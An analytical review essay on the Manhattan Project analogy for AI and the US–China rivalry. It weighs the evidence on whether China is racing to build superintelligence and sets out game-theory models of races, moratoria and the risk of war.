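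Horowitz and Kahn also object that the value of nuclear weapons is binary, unlike that of AI. Even one old, crude bomb changes a country's position in the world, and they cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as evidence of how much that threshold matters. They see AI as more like engines or aircraft carriers, which become more valuable as they improve. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, there is no single moment when one side has AI and the other does not, so a race to develop it has no obvious finish line.

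However, the nuclear threshold was not quite so clean. The bombs of 1945 could destroy a city, as Tooze points out, but only the hydrogen bomb, in the 1950s, threatened humanity as a whole. More importantly, Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, although they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. People such as Aschenbrenner want a crash programme precisely to reach superintelligence, so showing that today's AI resembles an engine does not refute them. Both they and their critics need to give reasons for their views on whether future systems will be different in kind.

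The difference in who buys the product is clearer. The Manhattan Project worked for one government, while AI companies sell to anyone who will pay, except customers that they or the law exclude. The Pentagon's annual request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The 2024 figure is only about 4% to 6% of what the bomb cost in today's money.

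AI can matter to the military even if the military spends little on it. In 1942 the army had to pay for all its plutonium because nobody else wanted any, whereas an army in 2026 can adapt a model that a company developed for office workers. The civilian market pays for most of the development and gives the company a reason to distribute its product as widely as possible, an incentive that makers of atomic bombs have never had.

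### Physical inputs

The two efforts are most alike in their dependence on scarce physical resources. Klyman and Piliero, who think the differences matter more overall, consider this the one similarity that helps anyone hoping to control AI. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model needs many advanced chips. In 2024 the United States and China together controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power.

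Backovsky and Bryson argue that all computation is a physical process that takes time, space and energy, although people sometimes call AI intangible because a model is software. Data centres need protection from intruders and hackers, much as nuclear power stations do, and American export controls on advanced chips already resemble the controls on some nuclear equipment. Spending is also similar, since most of the Manhattan Project's money went into fuel plants, and technology companies' capital spending goes largely into data centres and the chips inside them.

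Horowitz and Kahn disagree about how far the resemblance goes. A few suppliers dominate the most advanced chips. Nvidia designs them, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them using machines from the Dutch company ASML. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China despite export controls, and Chinese companies have a strong incentive to learn to make their own. Better algorithms can also get more out of the same chips, whereas even a better-designed bomb still needs uranium-235 or plutonium.

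Both pairs of writers can be right, because AI does have a physical bottleneck, but a rival can widen it or partly work around it. Chips are also harder to find than fissile material because they give off no radiation. Hatz notes this limit in the work of Sastry and colleagues, who still favour controlling chips. The comparison with uranium therefore supports the idea that chip controls can slow a rival, but it gives much less reason to think they can keep a rival out for good.

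### How the product spreads

The history of the bomb has no equivalent of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. A country that wants to help another build a bomb has to send reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies are likely to notice. The recipient then needs a missile or an aircraft to deliver the weapon. Klyman and Piliero argue that once a developer releases a model openly, almost nothing can stop it from spreading. Users can also remove its safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on data they choose.

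When Horowitz and Kahn wrote in 2024, many models only one generation behind the best were already free to download. They add that a model does not have to be the best to matter. If slightly older open models are good enough for most business, most crime and the main military tasks, then controlling the few companies that build the best models won't control most of the uses that people worry about.

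Many of the most capable models do not spread in this way. The developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and sells access, so it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Such a model spreads only if someone steals the parameters or the developer decides to release them. But selling access still differs greatly from guarding a warhead, because millions of strangers can use the model every day. Gibbons quotes two other writers on the nuclear comparison who conclude that "the world of nuclear weapons holds no comparable analog" to releasing such a capability to the public.

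An American lead in AI might be much shorter than its lead in the bomb, and this difference most weakens the case for a crash programme. The Manhattan Project gave the United States four years as the only country with the bomb. An American AI programme could produce the world's best model, and rivals could still copy or nearly match it soon afterwards. To keep its lead, the government would have to stop companies from releasing their strongest models, and so give up much of the commercial market that now pays for their development.

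### What an imperfect comparison can teach

Hatz argues for keeping the comparison despite these differences. The 43 works in her review use nuclear history to think about the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and safety rules within a country. Most do not treat AI as a kind of bomb. She finds that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, mainly because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses. Klyman and Piliero are less cautious and list arms races among the features the two technologies share.

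According to Hatz, the comparison is useful in three ways even where the likeness is poor. It supplies ideas, such as deterrence, that can help people say exactly how the situation with AI differs. It can help people avoid mistakes, as Ord's work on Soviet spies does, and it is also useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people in the 1940s proposed giving control of dangerous nuclear work to an international organisation. Her explanation of why differences are instructive is convincing as far as it goes: someone has to make the comparison to learn that inspectors cannot count software as they count fuel rods.

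Her sample does favour the comparison. She left out works that discussed it without examining a nuclear case in depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI, so most of the people she reviewed had found something useful in nuclear history. They were also working from a single case, since nobody can rerun the first nuclear age to see what a different policy would have done. A RAND comparison of several historical models for governing technology reaches a similar but more modest conclusion, that none of them fits AI perfectly and each has something to teach.

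None of this answers Tooze's main complaint, which is about how the comparison affects people who are not studying it. Tooze thinks historical analogies tend to be comforting because everyone knows how the story ended: the superpowers managed their arms race, and the West won the Cold War. People who invoke the Manhattan Project say much less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and he fears that they underestimate how new the present situation is. A scholar who lists the differences is fairly safe from this, unlike a politician who invokes the original project's success by promising a new Manhattan Project.

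Martin and Halina describe five differences between AI development and the atomic bomb programme, but they also find one strong similarity, which is that making a technology work is not the same as managing it well. In the Franck Report of 1945, a group of physicists working on the bomb in Chicago urged the government not to use it militarily. They foresaw an arms race and great difficulty in bringing the weapon under international control. The government used it anyway. People who build AI may also find that those in power want to use it in ways they did not intend.

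Governments can partly choose how closely AI development resembles the Manhattan Project. A government could change its secrecy, ownership and main customer by merging the companies, classifying their research and buying the result. This would make AI development much more like the wartime project than it is today. But anyone with the parameters could still copy the product, and most of the world would still want it for purposes other than war.

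## Are the United States and China racing to build superintelligence?

American companies are racing one another to build AGI, and the American and Chinese governments compete over the economic and military uses of AI. There is much less evidence that China's government is trying to reach superintelligence first, and the case for a new Manhattan Project depends on that claim. Evidence for one of these three contests may not be evidence for the others, though people often treat them as one. For instance, China's government could subsidize factory robots to make factories more productive without trying to build a machine far cleverer than any human.

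### The race between companies

American companies name AGI as a goal, spend heavily on it and speed up in response to each other, as companies racing for it would. The leading developers are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars, according to a 2025 article in The Wire China by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI governance, and the researcher Kristy Loke. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think that the race to AGI is real, but that American companies are racing each other and using the prospect of Chinese AGI to justify it.

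Chinese companies have at least joined the race. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing AGI, according to Transformer. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, which does much more computation before it answers. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, and Meta then reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had done it. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, use these events to show how fast knowledge spreads. The events also show American and Chinese companies reacting to each other within months.

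The Chinese companies have far less money. Zhipu raised about $2 billion from private investors and its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But private investment leaves out whatever the Chinese state spends, and low spending doesn't prove low ambition, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants will spend less whatever it hopes to build. At a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, one speaker quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had "never been the problem" and that bans on advanced chips were.

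### Economic and military competition

The two governments compete openly over the uses of AI. The Trump administration's 2025 action plan begins by declaring a race for "global dominance", and David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said that winning meant the world running on American technology rather than China's. In 2017, China's State Council set a goal for the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. China's main current strategy, AI Plus, aims to spread AI across industries. Transformer describes the strategy's most urgent purposes as boosting the economy and coping with demographic problems.

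Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in Transformer, says Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient and widely used, and to build it into physical machines. China already leads in robots, according to the AI Index. This competition looks much like the rivalry over cars or solar panels, in which both countries can gain and neither expects to win permanently.

AI development may not be a contest between only two countries. In *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021), Joanna Bryson and Helena Malikova tested the idea of a two-power contest using internationally registered AI patents and the market value of the companies that held them. They chose these measures partly because people who describe such a contest often use them, so the data should have favoured that description. They still found too little evidence for such a stark division. However, their data came from before ChatGPT, and neither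 patents nor market value show who can build the most capable model. Their result weakens the claim that everyone else must choose between two AI superpowers, but it can't settle whether those two are racing now.

Military use of AI comes closest to an arms race in the strict sense. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the armed forces to build AI into various systems and said that "speed wins". China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, but his figure needs independent support because he ran Scale AI, which was selling AI services to the Pentagon.

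The United States and China would be in an arms race, by Colin Gray's definition, if each were rapidly improving its military AI with the other's forces in mind. Official statements make that plausible, though they are weak evidence of what either army has deployed. Most such improvements don't require superintelligence. Russia and Ukraine, for example, already use drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission. An arms race in military AI could therefore be well under way without either government trying to build superintelligence.

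### What China's government wants

A government racing to build superintelligence would probably state that goal or, if it wanted secrecy, at least gather chips and leading researchers into one programme. Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that called for an American AGI programme in 2024, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter, searched the commission's report for evidence and found none. He also read China's 2017 plan, which aimed for an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030. He judged that target only slightly more optimistic than ordinary market forecasts.

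A 2017 industrial plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted in 2024. Lovely's stronger point is that a commission with every reason to publish evidence of a Chinese AGI programme published none.

According to Transformer, China's AI Plus strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which is cautious language for a national plan. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so the phrase may refer to something less ambitious than an English reader would assume. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as American critics of the nuclear comparison do.

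The Chinese government's actions are better evidence than its words. Export controls have left China short of the best chips. Chris McGuire explains in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that the controls have separated the two countries' supplies, so China now has to design and make its own chips. He thinks total computing power matters most, and that large numbers of weaker chips can make up for lower quality only to a point. A Chinese crash programme would therefore probably have to take chips from many companies and pool them. Transformer found no concerted government move to do this.

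China's government also supports the release of open-weight models. It would be unlikely to let companies give away their best models if it expected one model to decide the balance of power.

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the strongest claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote him with approval in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) but are more careful, saying that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it were in such a race, "at any rate in public".

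They doubt that the US government has been racing consistently either, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. American officials disagree with each other about AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea that it was imminent "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

Much of the criticism of the claim that the two countries are racing comes from a small group. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote or co-wrote the chapter, the article in The Wire China and the paper on which Transformer's article is largely based, so they are not three independent findings. But other China specialists broadly agree with him. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

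The best evidence on the other side comes from CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University. Its researchers agree that China is ahead of the United States in spreading AI through society, but say that China "has by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". Besides large language models like DeepSeek's, China supports AI modelled on the brain, systems that link brains to computers, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Several leading Chinese scientists think embodied AI is the most likely way to reach an early form of AGI, so a robot programme that looks like ordinary industrial policy could also be AGI research.

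CSET's evidence rules out one version of the sceptics' argument, that China only wants useful software, but it doesn't show a race to superintelligence. China is funding several long-term approaches, which a government might do if it wanted AGI eventually but didn't know how to build it. A government that feared losing within a few years would probably concentrate its money and chips on the fastest approach. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close.

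China could still have a secret programme that its public plans don't reveal. In 1942, Georgii Flerov correctly took the silence of Western physicists as a sign of secret work. A Chinese programme would be harder to hide if the government had to take scarce chips from well-known companies. Foreign intelligence agencies may also know things that outside researchers do not. The public evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the Chinese state is racing to build superintelligence.

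### How far behind are Chinese models?

The most capable Chinese models are probably between four and eight months behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single index and finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind.

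Stanford's AI Index suggests a much smaller gap. It reports that the performance gap has "effectively closed" and that the two countries' models "have traded the lead multiple times since early 2025", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by only 2.7%. Epoch, by contrast, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. The two organisations must be using different tests or scales, and a percentage doesn't measure the same thing as a delay. When scores are rising slowly, a model that is 2.7% behind can still need many months to catch up.

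In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the newsletter writer scaling01 explains that the gap in months also depends on how it is measured. Companies release models at intervals, so a new Chinese model's score rarely matches an American model's exactly. Suppose American models scored 140 in January and 150 in July, and a Chinese model scored 145 in December. The Chinese model's lag is 11 months if measured from the January model and five months if measured from the July model. A straight line between the two American scores passes 145 in April, which gives a lag of eight months. scaling01 prefers this last method, which fits a smooth trend to the data.

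All these measurements cover only models that outsiders can test. American companies hold back some of their strongest systems, so the lead inside their laboratories could be longer than the public figures suggest. CAISI's result covers only one model in one month. More recent evidence suggests that the gap may be narrowing. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has found the best open-weight models only four months behind the best closed ones on average. Epoch AI compares open and closed models rather than countries, but Chinese companies have released dozens of open models. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3, unsettled financial markets in the summer of 2026, according to DW.

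Some of China's progress may come from copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, which can transfer much of that model's ability without access to its parameters. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Arbel and Tokson add that DeepSeek's V3 repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes.

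Anthropic competes with these companies and has lobbied for tighter controls on China, so its accusation needs outside confirmation, though the numbers are specific enough to check against Anthropic's records. If the accusation is right, Chinese companies badly want to keep up. But a company content to follow closely at low cost would also copy, and copying doesn't show that the state directed the work. The accusation is a better argument for stronger security at American companies than for a crash programme, because a faster American leader would also give its followers better answers to copy.

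### Is there a finish line?

Arbel and Tokson reject the idea of a race, even if both countries are trying hard. The race to the Moon ended with a landing, but they see no such end point in AI. Military capabilities keep accumulating, and rivals learn each new technique from published papers, released models, departing employees or spies. In the commercial market, customers can switch between models easily, so an early lead may not last. They conclude that an American lead is worth having, much as it would be in other industries, but that it can't justify regulating AI without the usual weighing of costs and benefits.

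Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips have lasted for decades, because these technologies depend on factories and on practical skills that are hard to write down. They think AI algorithms spread much more easily. American chips, data centres and power supplies might give a more durable advantage than any one model.

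Superintelligence is the hardest case for their argument. If the intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner predicts happened, other countries might never catch up with the first one to start it. They reply that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and that shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader down. This makes a permanent lead doubtful but doesn't rule it out, and they accept that the strategic advantages of superintelligence could be enormous. Their case against pursuing it therefore rests mainly on the danger of building something nobody knows how to control.

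People can race towards a finish line that doesn't exist. Verity Harding, who directs Cambridge's AI and geopolitics project, agrees that AI has no finish line, but fears what leaders will do if they believe there is one. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports her argument that leaders who can't tell where the race ends will refuse to slow down or help other countries. If she is right, the lack of a finish line could make a race longer and harder to stop.

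### Can talk of a race create one?

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of talking about an AI race from those of an actual race, and warned that either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely. They also recognised that the talk reflected real changes, including China's announcement that it aimed to lead in AI.

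Talk of a race could produce one through the security dilemma. If American leaders say that China is racing and respond with more spending and tighter chip controls, Chinese leaders may see this as an attempt to hold their country down. They may then start the crash programme that the Americans feared, which would seem to prove the Americans right. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a "hyperstition" because it makes itself true through the actions it inspires. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), which introduces a collection of essays from Harding's project, gives a similar warning. One contributor, the war historian Lawrence Freedman, shows that domestic pressure can lock states into such competitions as much as real strategic need can.

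So far, people have argued for this effect much more than they have shown it. The American half is fairly well documented. Transformer traces how fear of losing AGI to China helped motivate the Biden administration's chip controls, and those controls pushed China to build its own supply of chips. There is also a little evidence of harm to cooperation. At a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of the American action plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures.

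But China can make its own chips without racing to build superintelligence. If talk of a race were enough to start a Chinese crash programme, one might expect some sign of it by now. Yet China's five-year plan mentioned AGI only in passing, though it came out 16 months after the American commission called for a Manhattan Project and eight months after the White House declared a race for dominance. Chinese leaders may have discounted the talk because the US government had not started a crash programme either, and they might respond very differently if it did.

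A false belief about a rival can drive spending. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Lovely points out that the Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. By then the warnings had helped to justify a large American build-up. This is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project for a race that begins with a mistake. However, the two superpowers were already bitter rivals, and it is hard to say how much the warnings added.

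### Who gains from the talk

AI companies have used the idea of a race with China to ask for money and resist regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer. The *New Yorker* reported that one official later concluded "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In its submission on the 2025 action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used competition with China to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

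The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it brings them government support. Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models said it would let China take the lead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for their website. Military suppliers have also benefited. Palantir, whose chief executive warns that either America or its adversaries will own AI, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $10 billion.

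Some companies have the opposite interest. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China and calls export controls "misguided", though it too says that America wins by spreading its technology. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it. But the companies' interests are a good reason to ask for evidence that China is racing, especially because they have been making the claim since 2017 and there is still so little public evidence for it.

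### What would change the verdict

The clearest sign that China was racing to build superintelligence would be a government order to pool computing power for one or two laboratories. Other signs would be a dated target for AGI in a national plan, a large budget for it, or a ban on publishing the weights of the best models. The ban alone would be ambiguous, because the government might only want to prevent misuse or protect its companies' profits. Together with pooled chips and restrictions on researchers' travel, it would look much more like the beginning of a Manhattan Project.

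A Chinese model that overtook the American ones would show that China could win a race to superintelligence, but it would not prove that China is in one, since a company might have built the model for ordinary commercial reasons, as American companies do.

In the United States, the signs of a race would be the measures that the 2024 commission and Aschenbrenner proposed, such as large public funding for AGI and a merger of the leading companies. Chinese officials would be watching for the same measures, so an American programme meant to win a race could start one.

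## Does racing pay, even for the winner?

A race to superintelligence would benefit a country that finished well ahead, kept control of what it had built, and avoided both starting a war and losing its work to spies. These conditions are hard to meet together. A careful programme is slower and so easier to overtake. A long lead leaves time for safety work but gives rivals more reason to attack.

Researchers have studied these trade-offs with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Their models can show what someone has to believe for racing to make sense, but not how likely a disaster is, because the researchers choose the numbers that go in.

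### The cost of being careful

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that much later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three numbers describe each team:

- Capability is how good the team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between zero and a maximum.
- Safety level is how many precautions the team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). It is also the probability that the team's AI, if it wins, causes no disaster.
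- Enmity is how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so every precaution slows a team down. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus the enmity between the teams.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is D ahead of the next team. The leader can use part of its lead for safety, but if it uses too much, the next team can drop its precautions and overtake it. If enmity is e, the leader chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1.

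With a lead of 0.3 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader picks a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The second team would have to drop all its precautions to tie, and would then be certain to cause a disaster, so it gains nothing by doing so. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.4, the second team could win with a level just under 0.1. It would take that risk because, at maximum enmity, the leader's success is worth nothing to it.

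If the enmity is only 0.5, the leader picks a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The second team could catch up by cutting its own safety level to 0.3, but it would gain nothing. It values the leader's success at half its own, so a 60% chance that the leader succeeds is worth as much to it as a 30% chance of succeeding itself.

The formula supports part of Aschenbrenner's case, because doubling the lead doubles the winner's safety level until it reaches 1. But halving the enmity has the same effect, so a country would be no safer if doubling its lead also made its rival twice as hostile.

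In this model, knowing more about the competition makes the race more dangerous. For two teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities anywhere from 0 to 1, the formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and 67% if both know every capability. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. This complicates the case for openness between rivals, though knowing how strong a rival is differs from knowing whether it is keeping a promise. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make agreements harder to reach.

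The model leaves out several complications, such as teams that hate some rivals more than others or change their behaviour as the race goes on. Other omissions matter more for the argument about AI. In the model, no team can refuse to race, steal a rival's work or bomb its data centre. Precautions only slow a team down, though in practice an AI that reliably follows instructions may also be more useful. The model also assumes that a disaster is no worse for a team than the success of a rival it hates enough, even if the disaster would kill everyone and the rival's success would not.

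### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

A country's best choice also depends on what it expects its rival to do. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the racer's view as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table uses their numbers, with the United States and China as the players. The American result comes first in each pair, and higher numbers are better.

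| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. It should therefore race in either case, and so should China. Each then gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back is worth little in this game, because each side gains by breaking it.

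In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each player wants to cooperate as long as the other does. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together.

| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| United States races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does best by holding back if China holds back, but it should still race if China races. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both stable, and which one results depends on trust. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that China will do the same.

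In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a similar table but value mutual restraint at 10, which lowers the required chance to one in nine. They therefore think inspectors would not need to catch every violation. These thresholds are only illustrations, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers not to put much weight on their numbers beyond how they rank the outcomes.

They turn one game into the other in three steps. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt only when they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would bring its own benefits. A racer who expects little from cooperation can reject that last step, so the tables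 clarify the disagreement but don't settle it.

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that countries tend to speed up when the benefit of being first exceeds the risk they see in rushing. When the risk is larger, countries may still speed up, but an agreement to slow down becomes more stable. In their basic model, exactly one country always develops AGI, so the model can't show whether a complete halt would work. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control, and concludes that these could create conditions for cooperation.

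### When would a moratorium pay?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a game in which two states can each race to superintelligence or pause, and calculates where the incentives change. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A pausing state takes no such risk but moves more slowly. A safe win is worth 1. Losing control means a loss of C for both states, and C can be many times larger than the value of winning.

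The table applies their formulas to two equally capable states. The winner's advantage is 1 if the loser gets nothing and smaller if the loser gets some of the benefits. Uncertainty here is about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence.

| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing pays even against a racer if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 1.6 | 8.9 |
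| 1 | Moderate | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | Low | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best by copying the other. Above 8.9, each does best by pausing, whatever the other does. A moratorium becomes easier to sustain when winning matters less or when nobody is sure that racing will work.

The figure of 8.9 is high because pausing alone does little to prevent a disaster. If both China and the United States race, the United States has a 50% chance of winning, and the chance of disaster is 15%. If only the United States pauses, its chance of winning falls to 18%, but the chance of disaster falls only to about 12%, because China will probably win with an AI that is no safer than before. This is the racer's best argument against pausing alone. It fails only for someone who thinks that losing control would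 be about nine times as bad as winning would be good. People might easily think so if they expect human extinction, but not if they expect an expensive accident.

The model also predicts that if the leader is far enough ahead and a disaster would do moderate harm, the leader pauses but the follower races, hoping to overtake. The United States is ahead, so American critics of a moratorium have reason to take this possibility seriously.

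Roussel and colleagues may overstate the benefits of pausing. In their model, a state that pauses faces no risk from its own AI and can still win. A real moratorium would be worth less if it ended before anyone had learned to control superintelligence. They also treat each state as one rational actor that makes one decision, and assume that both states agree on how bad a disaster would be. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe.

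They argue that governments increasingly see racing as dangerous, pointing to opinion polls, international declarations and new government safety institutes. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The public may be more worried than before, but a moratorium depends on how leaders see the danger.

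### Would a race lead to war?

The case for racing rests on the claim that superintelligence would let one country dominate all others. Katzke and Futerman accept that claim and argue that it makes racing extremely dangerous. A rival that believed it was about to lose its independence would have good reason to attack the project first. It might use cyberattacks or bomb data centres and chip factories, in the hope that the war would stay limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

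Better security wouldn't solve the problem, because if China can't keep up by stealing American research, it has more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways the United States could race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide its programme, but the programme would need huge data centres that satellites could see. Or China might think it could win, but then the race would be so close that neither country would have time for safety.

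The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the United States would have no reason to race if China had not understood the stakes. Aschenbrenner expects China to make an all-out effort once it does understand, so he could reasonably want the United States to finish before then. But a public American crash programme might itself convince China's leaders of the stakes.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a race would lead to a deliberate attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either risking nuclear war over a data centre that seemed to be doing harmless work. But they might take that risk if they saw an intelligence explosion under way, much as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962.

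The Soviet Union responded to the Manhattan Project by building its own bomb rather than attacking, which gives some support to the case for racing. However, it was an American ally at the time and had no practical way to strike Oak Ridge.

An AI race could also make war more likely without anyone planning an attack on an AI project. Rendall and his co-authors worry that it would speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. States that were falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a partial precedent. AI power is much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A country might not know that a hidden cyberattack had already weakened it. Like Ferguson, Rendall and his co-authors fear a crisis over Taiwan.

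Some scholars take a more favourable view of speed. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI. If the ambiguous period is worse, getting through it faster could help. Sarah Kreps's contribution, "Racing toward clarity", links faster development to greater strategic stability. Rendall and his co-authors acknowledge that advanced AI could also help countries monitor treaties and avoid miscalculation. But those benefits would come mainly after AGI arrived, and countries would have to survive the race to get them.

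### How much would the winner win?

A country that is ahead in AI may not win the race, and even coming first does not guarantee a decisive strategic advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a long series of levels. An AI at level 30 might easily overpower a country whose best AI was at level 15, but it would be much less likely to overpower a country at level 29. If progress is fairly continuous, the winner needs an enormous lead for a decisive advantage.

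Such a lead would be hard to build. More computing power and data bring diminishing returns, while followers can copy or steal the leader's work. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where level 5 means being able to withstand a powerful state's most determined attacks. Even with the best software, the leader would still have to build drones, sensors and missile defences, and factories take time to build.

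The dispute is hardest to settle over nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that superintelligence would not be decisive unless it could stop a nuclear power from retaliating. Rendall and his co-authors report that James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countries could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They are less confident that people can judge this, and compare it to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

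That comparison is a good reason not to be certain, but it doesn't show that superintelligence would be decisive. A very intelligent system would still need materials and time, and would have to search a large ocean for submarines. Leaders might also act on the fear of losing their deterrent, even if that fear were mistaken.

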